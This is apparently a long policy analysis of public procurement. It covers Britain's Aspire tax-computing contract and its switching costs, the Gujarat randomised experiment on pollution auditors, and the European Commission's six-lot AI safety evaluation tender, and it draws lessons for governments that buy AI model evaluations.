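Disability assessors can do much the same job for a new employer, but changing supplier is harder when the old one has built the systems the buyer depends on. In 1994 the Inland Revenue, which then collected most British taxes, handed its computing to the American firm EDS for ten years. The department valued the contract at £1 billion, before inflation or growth. The National Audit Office's *ASPIRE* (2006) puts the final cost at £2.5 billion and attributes the increase mainly to the department's growing demand for computing. Accenture had a separate ten-year contract from 1995 for NIRS2, the system that holds National Insurance records.

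The department's lawyers warned that competitors could challenge an extension of the EDS contract, so the department needed other bidders. It began planning in 1998, six years before the contract ended. Potential bidders showed little interest at first.

### Why rivals stayed away

EDS ran about 250 systems for the department with a staff of nearly 3,000. Nearly 100 projects, worth £439 million, would still be unfinished at the handover, and a new supplier would have to complete them to plans it had not made. EDS expected to spend only £4.4 million on moving to a new contract, while the eventual winner charged £37.6 million for taking over. A rival would have to either include such a cost in its price and look expensive, or leave it out and start with a loss. It might also spend millions on a bid that the department wanted only to bargain with EDS.

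NIRS2 had already shown how profitable a contract could be for a supplier without competitors. Accenture won it with a low bid, and MPs later thought it might not have understood how complex the system was. After an amendment in 2000, its annual profit margin ranged from 26 to 40 percent, and MPs said the extension it had negotiated was generous for one agreed without competition. These events are consistent with deliberate low-balling, but also with an honest mistake followed by an easy renegotiation.

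### Paying for a competition

Senior officials went to the large computing firms and promised them a fair contest. They offered to pay the costs that only a newcomer would face in taking over, and to ignore those costs when comparing bids. They paid part of the cost of studies in which bidders showed what they could do. They also agreed to pay up to about £3.3 million towards the losing finalist's costs of checking the department's systems and contracts, so that neither finalist would feel it was there only to keep the other's price down.

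Four groups responded and the department shortlisted three. In the final round, EDS and Accenture jointly bid £2,798 million, while the French firm Capgemini, with Fujitsu as its partner, bid £2,830 million. The department chose Capgemini because it considered its technical offer much better. Counting the takeover costs would have widened the gap from £32 million to about £65 million, little more than 2 percent of the price. The department and Capgemini signed the new contract, known as Aspire, in January 2004. It ran for ten years from that July, with an option to extend it by up to eight more.

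| What the department paid to change supplier | £ million |
|---|---|
| Contribution to bidders' studies and tenders | 7.7 |
| Losing finalist's checks | 0.9 |
| Capgemini's takeover costs | 37.6 |
| Help from EDS and Accenture with the handover | 5.7 |
| Advisers, officials' time and other costs | 23.1 |
| Total | 75.0 |

The National Audit Office judged that the incentives were justified because the £75 million total was about 2 percent of the contract's expected value. It reports that leaving takeover costs out of the comparison was important in persuading Capgemini to bid. Competition also seems to have lowered prices, since both finalists, including the incumbent, bid more than a fifth below the department's own £3.6 billion estimate for the work. But nobody knows what EDS would have charged without a rival, so the size of the saving is uncertain.

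The department could probably have paid less. It promised to cover takeover costs without defining them, and it settled the details after choosing the winner, when it had lost most of its bargaining power. Capgemini's first estimate was £75 million. The department got this down to £37.6 million, but that included a profit margin of 15.5 percent, and both sides lost time during the handover arguing about which costs qualified. The bidders' studies gave officials practice in new ways of working, but the department never directly used the results.

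### One smooth handover and one difficult one

Capgemini took over from EDS in six months without any major disruption. About 96 percent of EDS's staff on the contract transferred to Capgemini, as did 97 percent of its subcontracts. The department and Capgemini had named 280 people as essential, and 80 percent of them transferred. During the handover, EDS staff could leave the work only once Capgemini confirmed it had cover.

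Much of this depended on exit clauses that the department had added to the EDS contract in 2002, two years before it ended. The clauses obliged EDS to support and inform its successor. EDS also wanted to protect its reputation, and it paid a £65 million shortfall in the pensions of departing staff.

The handover of NIRS2 was more difficult. The department had little in-house knowledge of the system's technology, and it had to agree exit procedures with Accenture before it could give bidders essential information. Accenture's staff were less willing to move. Accenture also owned the intellectual property, so the department paid £14 million, on top of the £75 million, for the right to keep using the system.

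Capgemini and Fujitsu planned to move NIRS2 to new equipment in one step over Christmas 2004, but serious problems forced them to postpone it. Capgemini hired Accenture as a subcontractor and did the work in phases, finishing in September 2005. The delayed move cost £9.9 million, of which the department paid £2 million. The department did not establish every cause of the failure because its own total costs were still within budget. Keeping Accenture to support the system would cost another £8 million over three years.

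### How dependence returned

Only one of the 15 officials who had worked on the procurement remained soon after the award. The department also planned to reduce its own share of the combined computing workforce from about 30 percent to 20 percent. It had replaced one dominant supplier with another and would soon have fewer people who could question the new supplier's proposals.

In the first year the tax authority spent £539 million instead of the £384 million it had expected. Development projects and consultancy accounted for £125 million of the increase. Capgemini had bid higher margins on projects than on routine services, so it gained most from the work where demand exceeded the plan. This resembles skewed bidding, but project work is also riskier, which can justify a higher margin.

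In 2005 the Inland Revenue merged with HM Customs and Excise to form HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC). A year later HMRC moved Fujitsu's separate contract with Customs into Aspire rather than hold a new competition. The auditors warned that the larger contract could be even harder to compete for when it ended.

The National Audit Office's *Managing and replacing the Aspire contract* (2014) estimates that HMRC would spend £10.4 billion on the contract by June 2017, in 2013-14 prices. The model HMRC had used to evaluate Capgemini's bid had given a figure of £4.1 billion. Of the difference, £1.0 billion went on merging the two departments' systems, £3.0 billion on more ambitious changes and additional services, and £2.3 billion on a three-year extension. So HMRC received much more than it had originally ordered.

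However, HMRC did not find out whether another firm would have done the extra work for less. After 2004 it did not open any significant part of the contract to competition, although price comparisons had shown that it was paying above market rates. In *Managing and replacing the Aspire contract* (2014), the Public Accounts Committee's chair, Margaret Hodge, complained that HMRC had spent £5 billion without first checking whether other providers could offer a better deal. HMRC blamed technical constraints, the need to respond quickly to new laws and, at times, the contract itself.

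By March 2014 the main suppliers had earned £1.2 billion in profit, more than double the profit predicted in the 2004 model. Their margin averaged 16 percent, which HMRC considered comparable with the industry's, but the auditors said the contract's size and breadth made comparisons difficult.

#### What HMRC traded away

The original contract let HMRC compare Capgemini's prices with market prices and gave HMRC half of any profit above a target margin of 12.3 percent. The National Audit Office's *Replacing the Aspire contract* (2016) lists a series of renegotiations in which HMRC weakened these and other safeguards.

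| Renegotiation | What HMRC gained | What it gave the suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Savings | Three more years, to June 2017, and an end to its right to withdraw services |
| 2009 | Savings | Exclusive rights, a guaranteed minimum of spending, no price comparisons until 2011, and relief from sharing profits |
| 2011-12 | Savings and a limited right to withdraw services and hold competitions | Continued exclusive rights for Fujitsu and more relief from sharing profits |

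HMRC made these concessions because it needed savings to meet successive budget settlements. It estimated that it saved £750 million up to March 2014. The profit share it gave up was probably worth less than that. If the original 12.3 percent target had applied throughout, HMRC's half of the profit above the target would have been very roughly £100 million to £150 million.

The loss of competition is harder to value and may have been more expensive. HMRC had used price comparisons to negotiate savings, but in 2009 it agreed to suspend the comparisons. It also had no right to move work elsewhere, so it could not credibly threaten to do so in the next round of negotiations with Capgemini. The savings from the 2009 deal helped officials balance that year's budget, but their successors bore most of the cost.

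The systems worked well. HMRC and Capgemini completed 95 percent of major projects after April 2008 without a high-priority incident, and the time staff lost to computer failures fell by 86 percent in six years. This record strengthened Capgemini's position because HMRC had good reason to fear that a new supplier would do worse. The two sides also changed the scope, timing or budget of more than 80 percent of projects after agreeing them, which left HMRC with few fixed commitments to hold its suppliers to.

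### Breaking up the contract

From 2010 the Cabinet Office, which sets government purchasing policy, opposed long contracts with a single main supplier. It later limited computing contracts to £100 million and introduced a presumption against extending them. The Public Accounts Committee doubted that these rules were realistic for an organisation as large as HMRC. The committee also called HMRC "overly complacent" about the change ahead in *Managing and replacing the Aspire contract report published* (2015).

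HMRC was slow to use competition even where it could. Between 2012 and July 2014 it held competitions for only 14 contracts outside Aspire. Together they were worth £22 million a year, or 3 percent of what Aspire cost.

HMRC also wanted direct contracts with Fujitsu and Accenture, Capgemini's two main subcontractors, so that it could understand their services well enough to open them to competition later. Capgemini agreed in principle in January 2012, but HMRC made little progress until October 2014, when it promised MPs that it would finish negotiating by the end of the year. In January 2015 it took over the two subcontracts, worth about £250 million a year. HMRC could now manage the subcontractors itself, but it still relied on them, and it later extended part of Fujitsu's work to 2020.

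Bringing staff in-house went fairly well at first. In December 2015, 228 supplier staff and contractors moved to a new company owned by HMRC, and the company took over three services. HMRC set up a company because Capgemini's employees knew its old systems in a way few others did, but had higher basic pay than civil servants, and HMRC did not want to set a precedent for pay across government. The government's project reviewers judged the transfer successful. But when HMRC assessed about two-thirds of its computing staff, it found that on average they were not yet competent in a quarter of the skills their jobs required.

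HMRC had planned to bring in up to 3,100 people and end every Aspire service by June 2017. In December 2014 it reached a non-binding agreement with Capgemini on leaving Aspire by that date. Two months later the Department for Work and Pensions announced that it would extend its contract with a different computing supplier. Capgemini argued that the government had changed its position on extensions, and demanded extensions for itself in return for handing over other services early.

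HMRC had also promised ministers savings and extra tax revenue that depended on its systems running without interruption. It considered ending the contract in 2015, but this would have meant compensating the suppliers and moving very quickly. In March 2016 it agreed with Capgemini and Fujitsu to take eight of their services in-house, hold competitions for five and extend five to 2020 without competition.

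The compromise reduced the risk of disruption but made the break-up less valuable. HMRC estimated the new plan's net benefit at £233 million to £374 million, about 30 to 60 percent below its latest estimate for the plan it had dropped, mainly because it would keep paying suppliers' margins and overheads on more services. It expected the whole programme to cost up to £700 million and to save about £200 million a year by 2020-21, with three-quarters of the saving coming from removing or reducing those margins and overheads. These were 2016 forecasts, and project reviewers had rated the programme's success as in doubt three times in 2015.

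The £700 million is more than nine times what the department spent on changing supplier in 2004. The two sums are not directly comparable, because the £700 million covers a more complicated change and includes allowances for risks that might not occur.

### The switching costs an evaluation buyer would share

NIRS2 resembles an AI evaluation more closely than the rest of the tax system does. A single firm ran a specialised system, owned the rights to it and employed most of the people who understood it. A government that let an evaluator have the same control over its harness and test tasks might have to pay to keep using them. A new supplier might also need to hire the old one, as Capgemini did.

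Firms bidding for evaluation contracts would also fear wasting money on a losing bid, but the same remedy would work less well for smaller contracts. The Inland Revenue contributed £8.6 million to bidders' costs, which was only 0.3 percent of the winning price. The same share of a £2 million evaluation contract would be £6,000, which would buy very little of a specialist's time. An evaluation buyer would therefore have to contribute a larger share, though it could get more in return. If it paid each finalist to test the same model, it could compare independent results before choosing a supplier.

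A government replacing its AI safety evaluator could not count on staff moving to the new supplier, as they did when Britain's tax authority replaced EDS with Capgemini. UK employment law transferred EDS's employees to Capgemini on protected terms, and many of them had worked on the same systems for years. An evaluator's researchers may divide their time between several clients and have plenty of other job offers.

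A government that replaced its evaluation supplier would also risk being unable to compare new results with old ones, a risk the tax authority did not face. It might need both suppliers to test the same model during the handover, so it can tell how much their results differ.

A tax authority cannot stop collecting tax while it changes supplier, but a government can often wait a few weeks between AI safety evaluations, or give one to a second firm, unless a developer is about to release a model that might be dangerous. The government also would not have to move systems built up over decades. It has to replace many test tasks anyway, because they lose their value as models improve or as the answers leak into training data, and it can ask a different firm to write the new ones.

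## Gujarat's pollution audits: an experiment in how auditors are chosen and paid

In the Indian state of Gujarat, a factory that disliked its pollution auditor could hire another, so auditors had good reason to report what factories wanted. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement in a randomised experiment on 473 industrial plants, covering the audits of 2009 and 2010. They worked with the state's regulator and had independent teams measure the pollution again to check the auditors' reports.

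### Auditors who worked for the factory

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's High Court, which thought the board's inspections were failing, required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Each plant chose its auditor, negotiated the fee and paid it. The auditor had to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, take samples of wastewater and chimney gas, and report to the plant and the board.

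The rules for auditors looked strict. Audit teams needed specified degrees and a new certificate every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. The board could strike off an auditor for a false report and void that auditor's reports on other plants.

Officials thought the audit reports were too inaccurate to use in enforcement and hardly reviewed them. Industry then went to court to have the scheme abolished, arguing that the board did not follow up on the reports, but lost.

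Audit prices were also suspiciously low. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or about $200 to $300. Plants that stayed under the old rules during the experiment reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost roughly 40,000. Many of Gujarat's auditors probably avoided a loss at these prices by skipping some of the sampling. This differs from DeAngelo's account of low-balling, in which an auditor accepts an early loss and recovers it at renewal.

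### What the reform changed

The researchers listed 633 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, and assigned half of them at random to the reform. They then checked which plants the audit rules covered and dropped the others from both groups. That left 233 plants under the reform and 240 under the old rules.

Under the reform, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant, and the plant had to accept it. Each audit firm received plants in proportion to its number of certified teams. The auditor's fee was a flat 45,000 rupees, paid from a central pool that the researchers had raised. They based the fee on the board's own charges for sampling and added a small margin.

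Staff from engineering colleges then back-checked a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places by the same methods. These colleges audited a different class of plant, so they did not compete with the auditors they checked. Half of the back-checks took place within ten days of the auditor's visit. Auditors knew a back-check might follow but not when. In the first year, the researchers specified no penalty for inaccurate readings.

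In its second year, the experiment tied auditors' pay to their accuracy. For each pollutant, the back-check reading was subtracted from the auditor's reading, and the difference was divided by the standard deviation of the back-check readings (how widely they varied). These results were averaged separately for water and air pollutants, and the auditor's score was the mean of the two averages. A score of zero meant agreement on average. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. One weakness of this formula is that overstating one pollutant could cancel out understating another.

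### Readings just below the limit

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also measured pollution at plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors beforehand. The clearest evidence of what the auditors had been doing comes from the results for suspended particulate matter, the fine solids and droplets in chimney smoke.

The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. At plants under the old rules, auditors reported 93 percent of readings within the limit, including 73 percent that were between 75 and 100 percent of it. In the back-checks, only 19 percent of readings fell in that range, and 59 percent were above the limit. If the auditors' readings had bunched just below the limit because plants cleaned their smoke just enough to comply, or because regulators had set the limit at a level most plants could just meet, the back-checks would have bunched there too.

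The back-checks also found more very clean chimneys than the auditors did. An auditor who took real measurements and falsified only those over the limit would have had no reason to make a clean plant look dirtier. Duflo and colleagues suggest that it was cheaper for auditors to write down a figure just inside the limit than to take and document a proper sample.

Across all pollutants, auditors reported about 85 percent of readings within the limit, while back-checks found 56 percent. The study measures false compliance as the difference, 29 percentage points. This figure is a share of pollutant readings, not of plants.

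The table compares the two systems near the end of the second year. "False compliance" is the share of readings that auditors reported as within the limit, minus the share that back-checks found within the limit.

| Measure | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
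| False compliance, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |
| False compliance, water pollutants | 27 points | 11 points |
| False compliance, air pollutants | 31 points | −3 points |
| Average gap between audit and back-check, in standard deviations | −0.30 | −0.09 |

The reform therefore eliminated about four-fifths of the false reports of compliance. Some misreporting remained, since auditors still reported far more particulate readings just under the limit than the back-checks found.

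The result is not explained by better auditors joining the reformed scheme. Of the 34 audit firms active in 2010, 15 worked under both sets of rules at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the reform than at one under the old rules. A same-firm comparison of the gap between audits and back-checks found an effect similar in size to the overall one, but the sample was smaller and the effect could have been due to chance.

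About 30 percent of plants in each group submitted no audit in a given year. The researchers adjusted for differences between plants that submitted audits and those that did not, and their main findings on false compliance hardly changed.

### Whether the plants polluted less

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers surveyed pollution in both groups, including plants that had never submitted an audit. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the reform. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the economists' research network, obscures the weak result for air by describing the overall result as a 28 percent cut in air and water pollutants.

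The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the reduction in pollution came almost entirely from the dirtiest fifth of the distribution. This fits the way the board punished violations, which gave the dirtiest plants the most to fear from accurate reports. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 percent where it was over ten times.

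The average also depends partly on extremely high readings from a few plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the top 1 percent of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that these readings were genuine because the plants had records of violations and other high readings. They also estimate, very tentatively, that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300.

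### Four changes introduced together

The experiment cannot show how much each element of the reform contributed, because every plant under the reform received all of them. The sample was too small to test the elements separately, and the researchers doubted that some would work alone. Without checks, an auditor paid a higher fee could keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant. Back-checks would have less effect if plants still chose their auditors, since a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. Random assignment would not help much if the fee were too low to pay for the sampling.

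The higher fee alone was probably not enough. The reform paid auditors 21,000 rupees more per audit, but the researchers estimate that doing the work properly cost them an extra 26,000. On average, an auditor who switched from inventing readings to taking them earned slightly less than before, and could have earned much more by accepting the higher fee and still inventing them.

The threat of a back-check can explain why auditors did not invent readings to save money. Suppose an auditor saves 26,000 rupees by inventing its readings, and a back-check exposes the fraud one time in five. Cheating is then unprofitable if exposure costs the auditor more than 130,000 rupees, or about three audit fees. The experiment set no such penalty in its first year, but auditors could reasonably fear losing later assignments or their certificates. Duflo and colleagues also cite Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003),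 who found that higher wages reduced corruption in hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires only when an audit was reasonably likely.

Plants under the old rules also provide tentative evidence that back-checks improve accuracy. When the colleges began checking there, audit firms that had recently had a reading checked reported more accurately at other plants under the old rules. Reporting did not improve in this way at plants under the reform, where auditors had expected checks for nearly two years.

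Accuracy pay began at the start of 2010, later than the reform's first three elements, and this timing provides some evidence of its effect. Auditors under the reform reported more pollution than the others from the start, so the first three elements had some effect without it. Their readings drifted down during 2009, probably because plants were cleaning up, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the comparison group when accuracy pay began.

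This comparison is weaker than the randomised one. It uses the pollution that auditors reported, because the researchers had no back-checks at plants under the old rules until late 2010. Other things changed at the same time. The researchers had applied the pay formula to the 2009 readings to show each auditor how they would measure accuracy, and this feedback may have had its own effect. The number of audit firms working under the reform also rose from 18 to 27. Accuracy pay probably helped, but how much is uncertain.

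### From experiment to policy

Gujarat adopted much of the reform in 2015. 3ie, a non-profit organisation that funded the study, lists random allocation of auditors, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic auditors among the new rules. J-PAL's case study adds that software now picks the auditor, so neither officials nor auditors have a say, and that plants pay a fixed fee. Neither account lists paying auditors for accuracy as part of the new scheme. The board was still allocating auditors at random for 2020–21, according to Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020).

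India's Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), which audits public bodies, later examined 26 reports from large plants such as refineries and power stations. In *Other important issues*, a chapter of its 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, the CAG found that only six of them estimated a plant's total emissions and that five of those estimates were wrong. The board had not asked the auditors for the missing figures. The state government replied that its legal limits applied to concentrations, not total amounts, though it had told auditors to calculate the totals.

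These findings show that the board was making poor use of the reports, but not that auditors had gone back to inventing readings. The board had little capacity to do better. The state had abolished 223 of the board's posts in 2018. Between 2007–08 and 2019–20, the number of pollution permits more than tripled, but the board increased its yearly samples by only a quarter.

Another state, Odisha, introduced a similar scheme for medium-risk plants in 2017. Under the Odisha State Pollution Control Board's circular *Third party inspection of medium risk industries (Orange category)* (2017), plants pay a fixed fee to the board, which picks an auditor at random and pays it. An auditor that files a false report can lose its place on the panel and may face blacklisting. However, the circular does not provide for regular back-checks, and a plant that submits an audit is normally exempt from the board's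 routine inspections, so the board gave up many of the measurements that could have exposed a false report.

National rules followed in August 2025. They provide for auditors to be assigned at random, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. The National Productivity Council, a government body, will certify auditors and monitor their work, according to Deccan Chronicle's *National Productivity Council To Act As Designated Agency For Environment Audit*. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that unclear authority and limited transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

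This shows that the reform is practical enough for governments to copy, but it does not replicate the experiment. Gujarat extended its new rules across the state, leaving no comparison group there. Duflo and colleagues measured the effect over only two years and warned that it might fade, for instance if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

### What carries over to AI evaluation

J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* argues that adapted versions of the reform would probably produce similar results in other sectors. A government that buys AI evaluations should expect a smaller improvement, because some of Gujarat's came from no longer letting plants choose and pay their own auditors, and such a government already chooses and pays the evaluator itself.

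Many evaluators, however, also sell services to AI developers. In Gujarat, audit firms reported more honestly under the reform even while other plants were still hiring and paying them directly, which is somewhat reassuring. But an auditor in Gujarat had hundreds of possible clients and could risk losing one. An AI evaluator may have only a handful, and one of them may be the developer of the model it is testing. Evidence from credit ratings suggests that this matters. Strobl and Xia (2011), whose work Duflo and colleagues cite, compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

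Another difference is that a plant in Gujarat risked closure if it submitted no audit, while an AI evaluator often depends on the developer's goodwill for access to the model. Many plants still submitted nothing, and the researchers found signs that these included especially dirty plants under the old rules. If AI developers can decline a test, those with the most worrying models may be the most likely to do so. Random assignment only helps when the developer has to accept whichever evaluator the government sends.

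Random assignment also requires several evaluators who can do the same job. Gujarat had dozens of certified firms, and more wanted to join the reformed scheme than it needed. A government with two or three qualified AI evaluators could still choose between them at random. This would weaken an evaluator's reason to please the official in charge, because a friendly report would not win it the next assignment. The government would lose some continuity, but it could limit this by assigning an evaluator for more than a year. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor must spend time learning about a client.

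Back-checks are harder to transfer to AI evaluations. Collecting an air sample typically takes 30 to 45 minutes, according to *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, a project report for 3ie by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013). Someone who repeats the sample with standard equipment needs no more skill than the auditor. In one respect an AI model is easier to re-measure, because a developer can keep the tested version unchanged, while a factory's emissions vary from day to day. Rerunning the evaluator's own test on that version would reveal invented results or faulty records, but it would also repeat any weakness in the elicitation. To find such a weakness, a second team has to try eliciting the model's capabilities itself, which could cost nearly as much as the first evaluation.

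Such a check may also miss the problem. If the second team gets the model to do something that the first team reported it could not do, the buyer learns that the first result was too low. But if both teams fail, the model may be incapable, or neither team may have tried hard enough. If one evaluation in five is checked and every check exposes any shortcuts, the penalty must exceed five times what the evaluator saves by taking them in order to deter them. If a check exposes shortcuts only half the time, the penalty must exceed ten times the saving.

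Paying evaluators for accuracy is riskier still. In Gujarat, auditors and the people who rechecked their readings measured a physical quantity by an agreed method, so a gap between their readings was a reasonable measure of error. An AI evaluator paid for agreement with a second team would have reason to copy the methods it expected that team to use and to stop testing where it expected that team to stop. An evaluator that found an unusual way to make the model succeed would lose money for doing better work. A government could instead pay a bonus when an evaluator demonstrates a dangerous capability that the other team missed, since a recorded success is much easier to check than a claim that the model failed.

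## The European Commission's six-lot contract for AI evaluations

The European Commission, the EU's executive, divided a purchase of AI evaluations into six lots before anyone had bid. Firms can bid for each lot separately, and the Commission can award each to a different supplier. Britain's tax authority, by contrast, spent years trying to break up a contract it had placed with one main supplier. The buyer of the evaluations is the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose AI models. These models can do many kinds of task, and other companies build them into their own products.

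The tender is for "Technical Assistance for AI Safety". Before bidding opened, the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reported a planned value of €9.08 million. The estimate was €9.33 million when bidding opened on 10 July 2025, according to licitatia.ro's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), an entry on a Romanian public tender website. The money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology, according to Werner's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025). Bidders had 46 days, until 25 August, to find partners and write their bids.

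### What the Commission can do with the results

The European Commission's official notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, bases the purchase on three articles of the Act. Article 89 lets the AI Office monitor whether developers comply. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model to check compliance or to investigate systemic risks, the large-scale dangers that the most capable models might pose. Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to comply, reduce a risk or restrict the model's availability.

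Article 92 also allows the Commission to request access to a model, including its source code. An evaluator working for the Commission should therefore depend less on the developer's goodwill than one invited by the developer. But the Commission still has to know what kind of access to request. For instance, a tester may need a version with its usual safeguards switched off to find out the most a model can do.

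A developer could lose a great deal of business in Europe because of a restriction, so its lawyers and engineers would search the evaluation for faults. The contractors need to keep records that can withstand this scrutiny, which is a higher standard than a government needs when it buys an evaluation only to inform its own officials.

### The lots and their tasks

*Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025) lists the planned value of each lot. SamuelK works for a company that helps organisations bid for EU contracts. The yearly figures below assume that every lot lasts three years, as Lot 1 does.

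| Lot | Subject | Planned value (€ million) | Per year (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks | 1.80 | 0.60 |
| 2 | Cyberattacks | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| 3 | Loss of control over AI systems | 1.80 | 0.60 |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation of people | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| 6 | Software for testing AI agents | 1.08 | 0.36 |
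| Total | | 9.08 | 3.03 |

The first five lots have similar tasks, though their scope varies. The contractor holds workshops with the AI Office to produce a risk model, scenarios, and thresholds that will guide the later tests. It develops new tests, private to the Commission, and fits existing public tests into the same framework. It also writes a reference procedure and a reporting template for assessing risks with these tests.

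The Commission can also order complex evaluations on request. These include red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. The contractor gives regular briefings on new models, elicitation techniques, safeguards and incidents.

Lot 6 applies to several kinds of risk. It covers software, cloud computing support, and methods for testing models as agents, which use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks.

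The Commission could come to depend on the contractor that develops a test, because the same contractor also does much of the testing. The reference procedure partly solves this problem if it is complete enough for someone else to follow. The AI Office could check this by having its own staff repeat an evaluation using only the written procedure, while the contractor is still available to fill any gaps.

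The budget is small for so many tasks. Assuming a specialist costs €150,000 a year with overheads, Lot 1 pays for four people and the whole tender for about 20. Stein and colleagues estimated hundreds of staff, with up to a dozen on a single threat, and Lot 1 alone covers four kinds of weapon. The contractors can probably build useful tests, but they could not examine every important new model in depth.

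### What remains unknown about the terms

The notice describes the work but contains no award criteria or contract terms. A search found neither the tender specifications nor the award notice. The weight given to price, the number of bids for each lot, the final contract values and the winners of Lots 2, 3, 4 and 6 are therefore unknown.

The notice also does not specify who owns the results, what the contractors must keep confidential, which conflicts of interest disqualify them or how much they can subcontract. It does not explain how the Commission accepts or rejects a deliverable, or when the Commission can end a contract. These terms largely determine whether the design works. For example, the Commission will pay a contractor in full for a weak risk model unless the contract defines an acceptable one.

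SamuelK's post gives some idea of who could compete. He advised organisations with fewer than 15 people to find a partner, thought those with 15 to 50 might manage alone, and told all of them to have at least one significant reference project. In his experience, large AI tenders usually went to the same consultants, who knew the paperwork but not the subject. He was looking for bidders to advise, so he had a reason to stress their need for help with the paperwork.

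The two winners that have announced their selection only partly fit this picture. A group of AI safety specialists won Lot 1. Technopolis Group, a consultancy, won Lot 5, according to its *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026). Its partners include the Dutch research organisation TNO, Algorithm Audit, WIK-Consult, Spark, and academics from Leiden and Oxford. The work began in January 2026 and runs to the end of 2028.

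Technopolis had already helped the AI Office prepare its Code of Practice, voluntary rules that developers can follow to comply with the Act. Its work will now include designing a "technical compliance toolkit". Because of this experience, the Commission should have less to explain, but Technopolis may also have had an advantage over bidders without inside knowledge of the AI Office's thinking. A buyer can reduce that advantage by giving every bidder the relevant background papers.

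### Who does what in Lot 1

FAR.AI (2026) announced the result of Lot 1 in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation founded in 2022, leads a consortium with SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on risk modelling. The three subcontractors are GovAI for threat modelling, Nemesys Insights for knowledge of CBRN threats, and Equistamp for engineering the tests.

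SecureBio (2026) describes all six organisations as consortium members, but the difference between a member and a subcontractor can matter. A subcontractor normally answers to the lead firm, so the buyer may know little about its prices or the quality of its work. Britain's tax authority took three years to turn its two main subcontracts into direct contracts.

SecureBio will supply existing biological tests and write new ones for threats those tests miss. It will also build software to make biological testing more consistent, check the quality of the tests, and measure how human experts perform so that the Commission can compare a model's scores with theirs.

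Comparisons with human experts are important because a model's score of 60 percent means little until the reader knows whether a trained virologist would get 30 or 90. They also give the contractor a good deal of influence over the result. Recruiting weak experts or giving them too little time will make the model look more dangerous than it is, while recruiting unusually strong experts will make it look safer. The Commission should therefore ask for the experts' qualifications, working conditions and individual scores as well as the average.

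The quality checks are less reassuring, and resemble DWP's arrangement, in which suppliers graded their own reports. SecureBio may divide the work carefully between different employees or partners, but the consortium would still be checking its own test. The Commission could ask a specialist from outside the consortium to review a sample of the questions and answers.

### Whether six lots create six competitors

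FAR.AI will also do red-teaming for Lot 4 as a subcontractor. No organisation is named for both Lot 1 and Lot 5. The known overlap between lots is therefore small, but it could be larger, because neither announcement names the leaders of the other four lots, including Lot 4.

If the Commission gives each lot to a single supplier, it will have nobody ready to replace that supplier, even if six different firms win the six lots. The firms would not compete for the same work, because the lots require different expertise. A virologist cannot easily take over a study of political persuasion, and a specialist in discrimination may know little about hacking.

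DWP divided its assessments by region, so it could compare its suppliers and give more work to Capita when Atos fell behind. The Commission divided its purchase by subject, so it cannot compare suppliers this way. If the Lot 2 contractor finds more dangers than the Lot 1 contractor, that contractor may be better at testing, or models may be better at hacking than at biology.

Dividing the work also let small organisations bid for the subject they knew without having to cover the rest, and it meant that most of the programme would keep running if one contractor failed. I think the choice was reasonable, since a single contract would probably have gone to a large consultancy that hired the specialists as subcontractors. The Commission would then have had one firm to replace and less direct contact with the people doing the tests.

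The consortia have a mixed effect on competition. FAR.AI, SecureBio and SaferAI bid together instead of against one another, which in such a small field may have removed much of the competition for Lot 1. But when the contract ends, each of them will know the Commission's methods and people, so SecureBio, for example, could lead a rival bid at a lower start-up cost than a newcomer. The Commission can make such bids more likely by dealing directly with every partner and by forbidding agreements that stop partners from bidding separately next time.

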